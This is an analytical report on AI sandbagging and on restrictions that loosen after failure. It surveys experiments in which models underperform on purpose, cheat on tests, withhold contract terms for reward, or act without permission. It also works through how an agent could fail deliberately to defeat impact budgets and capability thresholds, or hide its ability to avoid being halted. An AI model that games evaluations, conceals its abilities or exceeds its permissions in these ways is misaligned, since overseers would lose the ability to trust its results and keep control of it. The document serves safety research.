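| Deliberate underperformance | The score falls when failure pays and recovers when it doesn't |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored zero on two sets of questions, which could have looked like extreme sandbagging. Chaudhary left the model out of the final comparison because it was unable to produce valid answers at all.

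Low effort is harder to rule out. If a developer tells an agent that failure will lead to another attempt with the network open, the agent may search less thoroughly even if it doesn't want network access. The log would look the same as after a deliberate failure, but the remedy might be different. Requiring the agent to list every local folder it searched could fix carelessness, but an agent with a reason to fail might search the folders and ignore what it found.

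Role imitation is the most serious difficulty in interpreting these tests. Language models learn from text that includes stories about machines resisting their makers, so a prompt that mentions a threatened AI system, a secret goal and a test may lead a model to continue the story. The developer still bears the immediate loss when a model fails because it is playing a role. But the test is less useful for prediction, because behaviour that depends on a dramatic prompt may not appear in an ordinary coding job.

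### Whether the prompt explains the results

There is a good case that current results mostly reflect prompting. *Propensities Please* first looked for models that would fake good behaviour without special instructions. It placed 13 downloadable models in situations where misbehaving would let them avoid threats such as restriction or decommissioning. None of the models showed signs of behaving well only because someone was watching. Most either refused to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test. To continue, the researchers had to write a hidden goal into the prompt.

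The results from Chaudhary's plain warnings support the same conclusion. The warnings gave models a reason to fail if they already cared about keeping their abilities, but scores barely changed.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined another kind of misconduct, testing whether coding agents would cheat when one of the tests their program had to pass contradicted their instructions. Five models cheated in 88% of the relevant runs. After the researchers added one sentence clarifying which requirement took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and the agent reported the conflict in all but one. Pressure on the agent made no difference once the instruction was clear. Some behavior that seems badly motivated may therefore come from a reasonable guess at what the user wants.

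One reply is that a goal doesn't have to come from the prompt. *Propensities Please* also tested a version of GPT OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward. Acting as a sales assistant, the model could earn reward by keeping quiet about unfavourable contract terms. The prompt explained the reward and the consequences of getting caught, but did not tell the model to pursue the reward. When the prompt said nobody would check, the model withheld the terms in 9% of runs. This rose to 33% after training on documents that made the claim more believable. The ordinary GPT OSS 120B, trained on the same documents, withheld them in well under 1% of runs.

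This comparison supports the theory's claim that an opportunity matters only if a system has a motive to use it, and it shows that training can supply the motive. However, the misconduct was dishonesty, not underperformance, and Redwood had deliberately trained the model to seek reward.

A second reply is that developers often give agents goals. An ordinary instruction to complete as many jobs as possible this week could give an agent a reason to fail the first job if failing would gain it network access for the rest. In that case, the behaviour could still be harmful even if it were a product of prompting, because developers use such prompts in practice.

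The evidence favours the sceptics' view that current models rarely sandbag without being told to, though any low figure is uncertain because some models recognise tests. It does not settle whether an everyday goal combined with a rule that rewards failure would be enough to cause sandbagging. Kimi had the everyday goal of helping users, but it also had an explicit instruction to underperform, and the researchers did not report how it behaved with only the goal.

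### Agents that could ask for more room

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* provides some evidence on whether agents seek looser limits. Ramp sells software for managing company spending, so its conclusion that businesses need spending controls outside the agent suits its commercial interests. The experiment is still useful because it gave agents a legitimate way to ask for a larger budget.

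Ramp's main agent, built on GPT-5.4, had a budget of 50,000 tokens for each programming task. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine what a run costs. If the agent used them all without an extension, the run ended and the task failed. Ramp showed agents a running count of their usage, but agents from several model families never mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages. When Ramp added a tool for requesting a larger budget, the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

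Ramp then stopped the agent at the limit and made it choose between extending its own budget and ending its work. It chose the extension 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. The agent's preference for continuing is unsurprising, since stopping meant failing its task. The 18-point difference shows that wording can change an agent's choice even when the options stay the same.

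These results concern requests for a larger token budget, so they are not direct evidence about deliberate failure. They suggest that this agent was not anticipating its limits. An agent scheming for a larger budget would probably have asked for one. But the extra tokens would have helped only with the current task, so the experiment offers little evidence about systems whose goals extend to later tasks.

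Other models ask for permission more readily. In the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, described in OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%) and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). A model that is willing to exceed its permissions has less reason to fail on purpose to get them loosened, so developers can't judge from its failures alone how strongly it tends to seek fewer restrictions.

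Ramp also tested whether a separate AI model could decide when to extend the budget. It assembled 100 unfinished runs, half of which would succeed with more tokens. Six models saw a snapshot of each run, including the files changed and the tests completed. They decided correctly between 49% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a "colleague" gave them the wrong advice, their accuracy fell to between 6% and 52%. A reviewer that struggles to tell which runs would succeed would probably also struggle to tell whether an agent was stuck or pretending.

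### The missing experiment

The existing tests resemble the classic ratchet more than they resemble relaxing restrictions after failure. Kimi and the models Chaudhary tested stood to lose something if they did well, whereas the coding agent stands to gain something if it does badly. The failure test treats these two incentives alike, but a model might respond to a vivid threat of losing its abilities and ignore the prospect of gaining network access.

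A wrong answer on a test question did not hurt any user, so u was probably close to zero for Kimi in the failure test. This makes sandbagging easier to produce than it would be on a real job.

A direct experiment would give an agent the same work under two relaxation rules. Suppose the agent first gets a programming job that it can nearly always finish with the network closed, followed by five harder jobs. In this invented example, it finishes 40% of the harder jobs with the network closed and 90% with it open. The researchers assign each run at random to one of these rules:

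- **Relaxation after failure.** The network opens if the agent fails the first job and stays closed if it succeeds.
- **A rule that ignores results.** A coin toss, made before the first job, decides whether the network will open afterwards.

When restrictions are relaxed after failure, an agent that does its best can expect to finish 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3 jobs, while one that deliberately fails the first can expect to finish 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. When a coin toss decides whether restrictions are relaxed, the same choices lead to 4.25 and 3.25 jobs, so failing only loses a job. If agents fail the first job more often when failure leads to network access, the difference can't come from inability, because the first job and its restrictions are the same in both cases.

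The researchers could then shorten the batch. If restrictions are relaxed after failure and only one later job remains, an honest agent finishes 1.4 jobs on average, while one that fails deliberately finishes 0.9. With two later jobs, the averages are equal. An agent that fails strategically should therefore fail on purpose when several jobs remain but not when only one does. A model imitating a scheming machine would have less reason to adjust its behavior to the number of jobs left.

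The prompt should never suggest failing. The researchers could ask the agent to finish as many jobs in the batch as possible in some runs, and only the current job in others. They could also vary how the agent learns the rule, stating it plainly to some agents and giving others only logs of earlier runs in which the network opened after a blocked download. A drop in performance among agents that had only the logs would be much stronger evidence about ordinary practice.

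To check for low effort, a further version of the test could respond to failure by giving the agent a tool that none of the later jobs requires. An agent that tries less hard because failure has no bad consequences would still do so in this version, while one that fails in order to finish more jobs would not. Researchers would count open refusals separately.

The researchers could detect a fairly large effect without spending much. They would need about 200 independent runs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in first-job success from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 88% would take about 3,800 runs under each rule. They should spread the runs over many different jobs, because repeated attempts at one job may all fail for the same reason.

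The experiment could avoid one weakness of the earlier tests because the researchers could make the rule true by opening the network when they had said they would. A sceptical agent could confirm this over several batches. The agent might still behave well because it recognised the test. If first-job success stayed the same under both rules, that would be stronger evidence against strategic underperformance when models seldom mentioned being tested and batches were long enough for failure to bring a large benefit.

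## Choosing the starting restriction and the size of each step

A developer can loosen a restriction gradually only if it has intermediate levels. A spending cap does, because it can be set to any amount. Network access is usually either open or closed, but a developer can add levels by letting the agent reach one website, then ten, then a hundred. The system gains less from each failure when the steps are smaller, but it can fail several times in a row to loosen the restriction further.

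Caps on a system's money or website access prevent only the kinds of harm the developer thought of. Researchers have therefore looked for an adjustable limit on how much a system changes its surroundings, however it does so.

### Measuring impact

Turner, who proposed the growing impact budget, measures impact with attainable utility preservation. This method relies on the idea that harmful side effects usually change what a system can achieve later. A factory robot that breaks a machine can no longer use it, while one that takes over the factory can do many things it couldn't do before. The method penalises both because it counts any change in the system's ability to pursue other goals.

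Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. The agent estimates how well it could pursue each of them after a given action, and how well it could do so after doing nothing. It then maximises

task reward − λ × (total change in ability ÷ total ability after doing nothing)

As an invented example, suppose there are two extra goals, and the agent could score 10 on one and 6 on the other after doing nothing. An action that changed these scores to 8 and 7 would change its abilities by 2 + 1 = 3. Dividing by the original total of 16 gives about 0.19, so a λ of 0.67 would take about 0.13 off the reward. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that avoided being switched off would become better able to pursue almost any goal.

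λ is the dial. Turner and colleagues tested it in gridworlds, which are very simple games played on a grid. In one, the agent had to reach a square without pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. An ordinary agent pushed the crate into the corner, but an agent with the penalty avoided this and still reached the square. Five random extra goals were enough. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished, because reaching the square ended the game and with it the agent's ability to do anything else. When λ was very small, the side effects returned. The researchers concluded that a designer can apparently start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes effective.

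In a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the method to more complex simulated worlds, but did not claim that it reliably stops an AI system from seeking power. All these agents had the penalty built into the formula they maximised. A developer would instead have to train an agent based on a language model to respect the penalty, or enforce a limit from outside.

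### Penalty weights and quantilizers

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, earlier proposed a similar dial. Their system maximises its task score minus μ times its impact, where μ is a weight the developer chooses. One of their measures of impact compares the world with one in which nobody had switched the system on, using millions or billions of varied quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the brightness of the night at the South Pole. They also cap the task score so that no amount of success can make up for an enormous impact.

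Armstrong and Levinstein thought the obvious way to set μ looked unsafe. A developer would start with a very large μ, at which the system does nothing, and reduce it until something useful happened. The developer might reduce μ a million times without effect, and the next reduction might take the system straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There might not even be a safe setting. If people noticed that the system had done anything at all, the news could affect economic policy or the future of AI, so every useful action might count as having a large impact.

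A quantilizer limits how unusual a system's actions can be. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a system that starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. The system ranks these actions by how well they should serve its goal and picks at random from the best share, q. When q is 1, the system imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the best action it can find. With a q of 0.1, no action is more than ten times as likely as it was for the person, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great as from the person's own actions. With a q of 0.01, the limit is a hundred times.

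The same limit applies to deliberate failure. If the people being imitated fail on purpose in one task out of 10,000 (an invented figure), a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 will do so in at most one out of 1,000. But the factor of ten applies to each choice separately, so a plan to fail four times in a row could become 10,000 times as likely as it is for a person. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A developer who lowers q after every disappointing result would gradually remove all the protection.

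### Raising the budget until a plan is good enough

Turner's procedure uses an impact budget, R. The system picks the plan with the highest value of

task score − impact/R

The impact budget R works like 1/λ. When R is near zero, the penalty for even a tiny impact outweighs the value of the task, and the system does nothing. *Towards a New Impact Measure* points out that nobody knows which new plans a larger budget will allow until they try it, so the developer raises R slowly and stops at the first plan that is good enough to use.

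Take an agent whose job is to speed up a slow website, and suppose it has three possible plans. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Task score | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the slow code | 0.6 | 3 |
| Seize other companies' servers | 1 | 30 |

Rewriting the code beats doing nothing when R is above 5, because 3/R is then less than 0.6. Compared with rewriting the code, seizing the servers adds 0.4 to the task score and 27 to the impact, so it becomes the best plan when R passes 27/0.4 = 67.5. The agent therefore rewrites the code when R is between 5 and 67.5.

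Turner calls this gap an α-buffer. Plans are α-buffered if the R at which a catastrophic plan could first become the best is at least 1 + α times the R by which a satisfactory plan has become the best. In the example, the ratio is 13.5, so α is 12.5. With an α of 1, a developer who multiplies R by less than 2 at each step cannot skip the safe range.

The precipice that Armstrong and Levinstein feared appears when the impacts are closer together. If seizing the servers had an impact of only 4.5, the agent would prefer it to doing nothing once R passed 4.5, before rewriting the code became worthwhile. However small the steps, the agent would go straight from doing nothing to the catastrophic action.

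A developer can't list every possible plan, but Turner showed that four estimates are enough if task scores run from 0 to 1. They are the largest impact that a reasonable plan might have, the smallest impact of any catastrophe, the task score of a good plan and the lowest acceptable score. In the example, these might be 3, 30, 0.6 and 0.3. Once R reaches 3/(0.6 − 0.3) = 10, the good plan beats every plan whose score is too low to accept. A catastrophe cannot beat doing nothing until R passes 30. The developer therefore knows, without comparing the plans one by one, that R must be at least three times as large for a catastrophe to be chosen as for an acceptable plan to be chosen.

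These estimates are only as reliable as the impact measure. Turner's result answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry if catastrophes have much more measured impact than useful work, but they doubted this assumption.

The starting point also matters, because a buffer is a ratio. If the developer measured impact in units a hundred times larger, the same plans would have impacts of 0, 0.03 and 0.3, and the safe range would run from 0.05 to 0.675. A developer who started at an R of 1, thinking it cautious, would already be above the safe range.

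Turner's solution is to make the unit tiny. The agent sets it to the estimated impact of switching on a device that uses a little energy to make one paperclip. In case that estimate is unusually large, the agent can take the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions, and keep the smallest value it has ever found. An error then makes the budget too strict, which is safer than making it too loose. Turner also penalizes any action that the agent expects to enlarge the unit, since the agent could otherwise loosen its own restriction that way.

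### How deliberate failure defeats the procedure

In Turner's procedure, the developer always raises R after a useless result and never after a useful one. In the terms of the failure test, qF is therefore 1 and qS is 0, which is the largest possible gap.

The buffer doesn't prevent strategic underperformance, because the proof assumes that the system picks the best plan for the current run at every value of R. Turner's reason for expecting it to do so holds only if the system's aims end with the run. If the system holds back, the developer takes the poor result as a sign that R is too low.

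Suppose the developer of the website agent starts with R at 1 and doubles it after each useless run. An honest agent does nothing at 1, 2 and 4, then rewrites the code at 8, so R stays at 8. An agent that fails on purpose also does nothing at 8. The developer can't distinguish this failure from the first three, when an honest agent would also have done nothing.

The next table shows what the agent gains by continuing to fail. It assumes that the agent cares about its score on later runs, that the final R is permanent and that nobody discovers the deception. The last two columns add up the agent's scores over all future runs if it gives each run 0.9 or 0.8 times the weight of the one before.

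| R when the agent starts working | Deliberate failures | Plan it then picks | Score per run | Total, weight 0.9 | Total, weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Rewrite the code | 0.23 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1 | Rewrite the code | 0.41 | 3.71 | 1.65 |
| 32 | 2 | Rewrite the code | 0.51 | 4.10 | 1.62 |
| 64 | 3 | Rewrite the code | 0.55 | 4.03 | 1.42 |
| 128 | 4 | Seize the servers | 0.77 | 5.02 | 1.57 |
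| 256 | 5 | Seize the servers | 0.88 | 5.21 | 1.45 |

The more patient agent does best by failing five times and then seizing the servers, while the less patient one does best by failing once and then rewriting the code. The less patient agent's deception is harmless here because the buffer is wide, although the developer wrongly concludes that the job needed an R of 16.

An agent has this incentive only if it judges later plans by the R that will apply then. If it judged them by an R of 8, seizing the servers would score 1 − 30/8 = −2.75, so it would have no incentive to raise the budget. Carlsmith thinks systems are more likely to adopt new standards than to keep old ones, which suggests that the agent would use the later R.

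### Why small steps can make failure cheaper

Raising R in smaller steps forces an agent to fail more often before it reaches a dangerous budget, but it doesn't solve the problem, because it also reduces what an honest agent gains from working. If the developer starts R at 1 and raises it by 10% at a time, the rewrite first becomes worthwhile at an R of about 5.05, where it scores only 0.006. Failing once more would raise R to about 5.56 and the score to 0.06 per run, more than nine times as much. An agent would choose to fail even if it gave the next run only 11% of the weight of the present one.

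The developer stops at the first budget that makes the work worthwhile, and at that budget the agent has almost nothing to lose by failing. Planners and regulators create the same problem when they set terms at which a firm only just breaks even.

The result is different if R is a hard cap, meaning that the developer blocks any plan with an impact above R and deducts nothing from the scores of the remaining plans. The agent can then get the full 0.6 for rewriting the code once R reaches 3, and can seize the servers once R reaches 30. With doubling, the agent has to fail on purpose three times to get from one plan to the other, which is worthwhile if it gives each run at least 0.85 times the weight of the one before. With 10% steps, it has to fail 24 times, and the factor has to be at least about 0.98. Small steps therefore help considerably if R is a cap that the developer can enforce, but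 may do harm if R only sets the penalty for impact.

Caps also have drawbacks. In this example, the safe range under a cap runs from 3 to 30, a ratio of 10 instead of 13.5, which leaves slightly less room for error. With 10% steps, an honest agent fails 12 times before the cap allows the rewrite, compared with twice under doubling. The extra failures delay the work and get the developer used to seeing the agent fail.

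The four estimates used for the buffer offer a better way to avoid both problems. They imply that an honest agent will have an acceptable plan by the time the price-setting R reaches 10. The developer can start at 10 and keep R fixed, so the agent gains nothing by failing. A developer who prefers to start lower can treat 10 as a ceiling. If the agent still hasn't produced anything useful at 10, then the estimates are wrong or the agent isn't picking its best plan. Either way, the failure doesn't show that a larger budget would be safe, though developers may well be tempted to keep raising it.

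### Loosening after harmless runs

Instead of loosening a restriction when the system is useless, a developer can loosen it when the system is harmless. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, developed a rule of this kind for machines that act on imperfect predictions, such as a robot moving among pedestrians. After each run, the developer records a loss between 0, for no harm, and 1, for the worst outcome on the scale. The restriction then changes as follows:

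λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

A higher λ is stricter, and η sets the size of the steps. Here α is the average loss that the developer is willing to accept, and is unrelated to the α of the buffer. With illustrative values of 0.05 for α and 0.1 for η, a run with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless run lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless runs to reverse the increase from one harmful run.

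Lekeufack and colleagues proved that this rule limits the average loss whatever tasks arrive, even if an adversary chooses them. The proof requires some setting, L, that is strict enough to stop the harm. If λ starts at λ₀ and the strict setting takes effect at once, the average loss over T runs is at most

α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

Each run changes λ by η times the difference between the loss and α, so the total loss after T runs is αT plus the overall rise in λ divided by η. When λ is at or above L, there are no losses, so λ can only fall, and it can never get more than one step above L. The total loss can therefore exceed αT by only a fixed amount, and the excess per run shrinks as T grows. If the strict setting takes several runs to work, as when a robot needs time to change course, the number of runs it takes replaces the 1 in the formula.

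Starting with a strict restriction greatly lowers the possible average loss early on. If L is 1 and the developer starts at zero, the average loss in this example could be as high as 0.16 after 100 runs. Starting at 1 reduces this limit to 0.06. Under this rule, very small steps tighten the restriction too slowly after harm. If η is 0.01 and the developer starts at zero, the limit is still about 0.15 after 1,000 runs. In the pedestrian simulations, the robot collided with people when η was close to zero.

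Overman and Bayati (2026) applied the rule to AI agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. In 300 software tasks, a loss meant the system chose code with a deliberate security flaw. In a text-based adventure game, it meant an avoidable ethical violation. The table compares their target average loss with the rate they measured.

| Target | Software tasks | Adventure game |
|---|---|---|
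| 1% | 1.3% | not tested |
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 17.0% | not tested |
| No restriction | 55.0% | 21.5% |

The measured rates are close to the targets, and the game's length of only 100 steps could account for the small overshoots. But this also means that a developer who chooses a target of 5% should expect harm in about 5% of runs. Turner's procedure stops when the system becomes useful, whereas this rule keeps loosening the restriction until harm occurs about as often as the developer allows.

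### What failure gains under this rule

A failed job and a finished one both have zero loss if neither does any harm, so both lower λ by the same amount. In the failure test, qF therefore equals qS, so the left side is zero. The website agent would gain no more from leaving the code alone than from rewriting it safely.

However, real work is more likely than doing nothing to cause accidental harm. If 2% of the agent's honest attempts cause a loss of 1, then with the numbers above, λ falls by an average of 0.003 after an honest attempt and by 0.005 after an idle run. An agent that wanted looser restrictions would get them sooner by doing nothing. The developer can remove this advantage by leaving λ unchanged after any run that produces no useful work. The limit on average loss still holds, because it depends on how far λ can rise and not on how quickly it falls.

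The rule also depends on the developer noticing the harm. Overman and Bayati could count the flaws because they had arranged for the agent to insert them. Outside an experiment, the developer records a loss of zero for a flaw that nobody finds, so the rule loosens the restriction.

### One grave loss after a long safe record

A limit on average loss allows an agent to do a lot of harm after it has behaved well for long enough. Suppose λ starts at 1, the setting at which harm stops, and the agent completes 1,000 harmless runs. With the same invented numbers, λ falls to −4. The agent could then cause the maximum loss in 53 consecutive runs before the restriction stopped it, and its average loss over all 1,053 runs would still be within the guarantee.

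For the software tasks, Overman and Bayati did not let λ fall below zero. With that floor, the agent in the example could cause only 11 harmful runs in a row. The guarantee still holds, because a floor can only make the restriction stricter.

Even 11 may be far too many, because a single run is enough to cause some kinds of harm. The rule caps the loss from each run at 1, so one irreversible disaster in 1,000 runs counts as an average loss of 0.1%, well below a target of 5%. Tightening the restriction afterwards would not undo the disaster. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should accompany checks on individual actions. Under this rule, a system planning one such act has no reason to fail at its work, but it has a reason to be harmless until the restriction is loose enough to allow the act.

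The buffer can be used to set a safer minimum for λ. In the website example, no catastrophic plan can be the best while R is below 30, or equivalently while λ is above 1/30. A developer could lower λ after harmless runs but always keep it above 1/30. The agent's record would then affect how freely it worked within the safe range, but even a long record could not take it outside that range. This protection depends on the estimate of the smallest catastrophe's impact and on the penalty actually governing the agent's behavior.

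## Tying freedom to demonstrated ability

A developer can also loosen a restriction when the system demonstrates an ability. The coding agent might have to finish three updates without network access before it can reach a single website, so failing a job would bring it no closer to an open network.

Tying freedom to demonstrated ability works well for useful tasks, where developers are happy to see more ability. It is harder to apply to dangerous abilities, because developers usually want to give the most capable systems less freedom.

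Bergemann and colleagues worked out when such an arrangement prevents underperformance. In their model, the developer announces a permission schedule, which sets the cap a system will get for each level of ability it shows in testing. A system can hide an ability by deliberately failing a test, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond it. A system with an ability of 1 can therefore claim the cap meant for an ability of 0.8, but not vice versa.

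Showing more ability must therefore never bring a tighter cap. If the cap for a demonstrated ability of 0.8 is looser than the cap for 1, a system with ability 1 will deliberately fail a few tests to get the looser cap. Caps that stay level or rise with demonstrated ability remove this incentive.

The condition is this strict because the system in the model loses nothing by failing a test. In the failure test used earlier, u and mK are both zero, so even a tiny drop in the cap gives the system a reason to underperform. A system that loses something by failing would accept a small drop rather than underperform.

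A developer might try to create such a loss by catching and penalising systems that hide their ability. However, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a system can reproduce a weaker system's behaviour exactly, no evaluator who looks only at behaviour can tell the two apart, however fine the tests. An inexact imitation can be detected only on questions where the two systems' answers differ in a way the evaluator would notice. Exact imitation is difficult, and small models told to fail have often done so clumsily. The proof also leaves open the possibility of detecting hidden ability by examining a model's internal workings.

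### How a system's aims affect the ideal cap

Whether the developer can accept caps that never fall depends on how the agent's ability is related to its aims. Suppose an agent repairs machines and decides how much of a fixed budget to spend on each repair. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent can see θ but would like to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. Its ability, c, is the most it can spend, and the developer sets a cap, ā. The agent therefore spends the smallest of θ + b, c and ā. The harm from each repair is the squared difference between what the agent spends and θ.

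A cap prevents overspending on cheap repairs but causes underspending on expensive ones. In the model, the benefit of raising the cap slightly is

(1 − ā)² − b²

This holds when the cap is above b. The first term comes from repairs that need more than the cap allows, and the second from repairs on which the agent would use the extra room to overspend. The two terms balance when ā = 1 − b. A developer who knew the agent's bias would set the cap there, or at c if the agent could not spend that much.

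Bergemann and colleagues give one formula in which bias rises with ability, b = 0.4c − 0.1, and another in which it falls, b = 0.5 − 0.4c. The table shows the caps a fully informed developer would choose.

| Ability | Bias, if it rises with ability | Ideal cap | Bias, if it falls with ability | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

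### If abler systems have worse aims

When bias rises with ability, the ideal cap for a system with an ability of 1 is 0.70, but that system can get a cap of 0.78 by looking like one with an ability of 0.8. The ideal cap peaks at about 0.79, for systems with an ability of about 0.79. If the developer announced the ideal schedule, every system more able than that would show an ability of only about 0.79 to get the loosest cap.

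Bergemann and colleagues proved that in this case the developer cannot do better than setting the same cap for every system. Testing doesn't help, because using the results would give systems a reason to distort them. If abilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 (an assumption made here for illustration), the best common cap is about 0.75. The most able systems then get more room than they should, while those with an ability of 0.8 get less than they should. The cap doesn't affect systems with an ability below 0.75, because they cannot reach it.

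In this example, the common cap raises the average harm from a system with an ability of 1 by only about 1%, from 0.0540 to 0.0547. But the model assumes that harm grows smoothly as the system overspends. If some irreversible act became possible at 0.72, a cap of 0.75 would allow it but a cap of 0.70 would not. The developer would have to hold every system below 0.72, including weaker ones that had no wish to do it.

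### If abler systems have better aims

When more capable systems are less biased, the ideal cap rises from 0.80 at ability 0.8 to 0.90 at ability 1. The cap at ability 0.8 is 0.80 because the system cannot use more than that, although a cap based on its bias alone would be 0.82. A more capable system has no reason to look weak, and a weaker, more biased one cannot pass the tests required for a higher cap. The developer therefore does as well as if it had known every system's ability and bias in advance.

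Here, a test of ability also tests a system's aims, because only systems with small biases can pass the hardest tests. This depends on the assumed link between ability and aims. If that assumption is wrong, a developer who relied on it would give the most freedom to the systems most able to misuse that freedom.

Bias might also be greatest for systems of middling ability. In a third formula from the paper, it is 0.08 for abilities of 0.5 and 1, but 0.48 for an ability of 0.75. The best schedule then combines the schedules for the other two formulas. With abilities again spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, every system between about 0.57 and 0.84 gets a cap of about 0.57, and above that range the cap rises to 0.92. Systems in the middle can't gain by hiding their ability, and the ablest can get a higher cap by passing tests that the others can't.

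A more capable system may understand better what people want, but it may also be better at pursuing something else unnoticed, and developers don't know which is true. In either case, a cap on freedom that rises with demonstrated ability removes the system's reason to hide what it can do. But such a cap is safe only if the developer has separate evidence about the aims of capable systems. Without that evidence, the same cap for all systems is the more cautious choice.

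### What safety frameworks do after a low score

AI developers' published safety policies mostly call for stricter safeguards as dangerous abilities grow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* examined policies from twelve developers. The shared elements it lists include thresholds at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. If such a policy is read as a schedule of permissions, a system's freedom drops at each threshold, so a system that could just reach a threshold may get more freedom by scoring slightly below it.

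Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if testing indicates that a model has reached none of the framework's thresholds, the company treats the model's risk as acceptable for further development and deployment. If a model has reached a threshold, the company must judge that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, at least before releasing the model to outside users. At the higher thresholds, the company also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

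The framework sets alert thresholds below critical levels to give early warning. This margin protects against accidental measurement errors and rapid progress between tests. It protects less against a model that hides its ability, because such a model can underperform by any amount.

One of the framework's thresholds concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. A model with these abilities is also well equipped to fail the test for them on purpose, so a low score is weakest as evidence about the abilities that make sandbagging possible.

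Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research is harder to avoid by underperforming. A model reaches it when people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially, and the company may judge this from its own experience as well as from tests. To stay below the threshold, a model would have to do poor work for months. It would give up far more that way than by answering a few test questions wrong, so u is much larger.

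Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has moved away from relaxing safeguards simply because a model falls below a threshold. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could release a model far enough below the thresholds with the lighter of two sets of safeguards, while a model above them needed the stricter set. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to require reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). The version that took effect on July 8 keeps these reports and puts its notes on the older safety levels in an appendix (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). A low score may still make a report more reassuring, but Anthropic still has to write one.

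Anthropic had already made one safeguard independent of the test result. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A model could avoid the report only by looking less capable in general, which would also make it less useful.

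Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. A score below High triggers neither requirement. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it listed sandbagging among its research categories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These categories cover risks that the company does not yet understand well or cannot measure properly, while the tracked categories have established safety procedures.

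OpenAI's practice in 2026 gives low scores somewhat less influence. In one announcement, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities. Requiring the company to rule out an ability is stricter than checking whether the model has demonstrated it, because a model that successfully hides an ability may still leave doubt. For its Astra model, OpenAI also introduced monitoring of everything the model does and writes while working, and required a test of the model's aims before wider use inside the company.

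It is uncertain how much a model would gain by staying below a threshold. Many of the safeguards required above it, such as checking users' identities and protecting the model from theft, mainly restrict people. A model that wanted only to be useful might care only about the delay they cause. But monitoring and limits on tools restrict the model directly, and a model that planned to copy itself elsewhere would also want to avoid the protections against theft.

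Developers can't resolve the conflict by giving more freedom to models with more dangerous abilities, but they can make safeguards depend less on results that a model controls. A developer might apply the strict safeguards to every model that is above a certain size or does well at ordinary work. This is the common cap again, and it burdens some harmless models. Alternatively, the developer could keep the test but require a convincing reason for a low score, such as evidence that further training could not bring out the ability.

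### Hiding ability to avoid a halt

Halting any system that looks highly capable is an extreme version of a falling cap. Mohseni (2026) analysed this rule in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* for systems whose aims are unrelated to their ability. In that analysis, under certain conditions, every highly capable system hides its ability, whether or not its aims are good.

A system will hide its ability only if what it loses by hiding is less than (1 − η)V, where V is what it gains by continuing and η is the chance that testing exposes it. If continuing is worth 10 and the system loses 4 by hiding (invented figures), it will hide unless testing has at least a 60% chance of exposing it. Hiding also works only if highly capable systems are fairly uncommon. If most systems were highly capable, people who learned nothing from the tests would halt them all.

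Under these conditions, catching a system hiding its ability gives no evidence about whether its aims are bad, but it is still a good reason to distrust that system's test results.

The result applies to well-meaning systems only if they value continuing. A system that cared about people making an informed decision might put little value on continuing against their wishes, and V would then be too small to make hiding worthwhile. The argument therefore does not rule out that good aims could produce honesty, but they would do so only if they included a willingness to be halted.

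Mohseni recommends that decisions to halt a system not depend on capability alone. If people halted a highly capable system only when it also failed a test of its aims, a capable system with good aims could safely show what it can do, while one with bad aims would still have a reason to hide its ability. Showing ability would then be mild evidence of good aims. This advantage would disappear if systems with bad aims could also pass the test, because they could then safely show their ability too.

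### When the developer revises the caps

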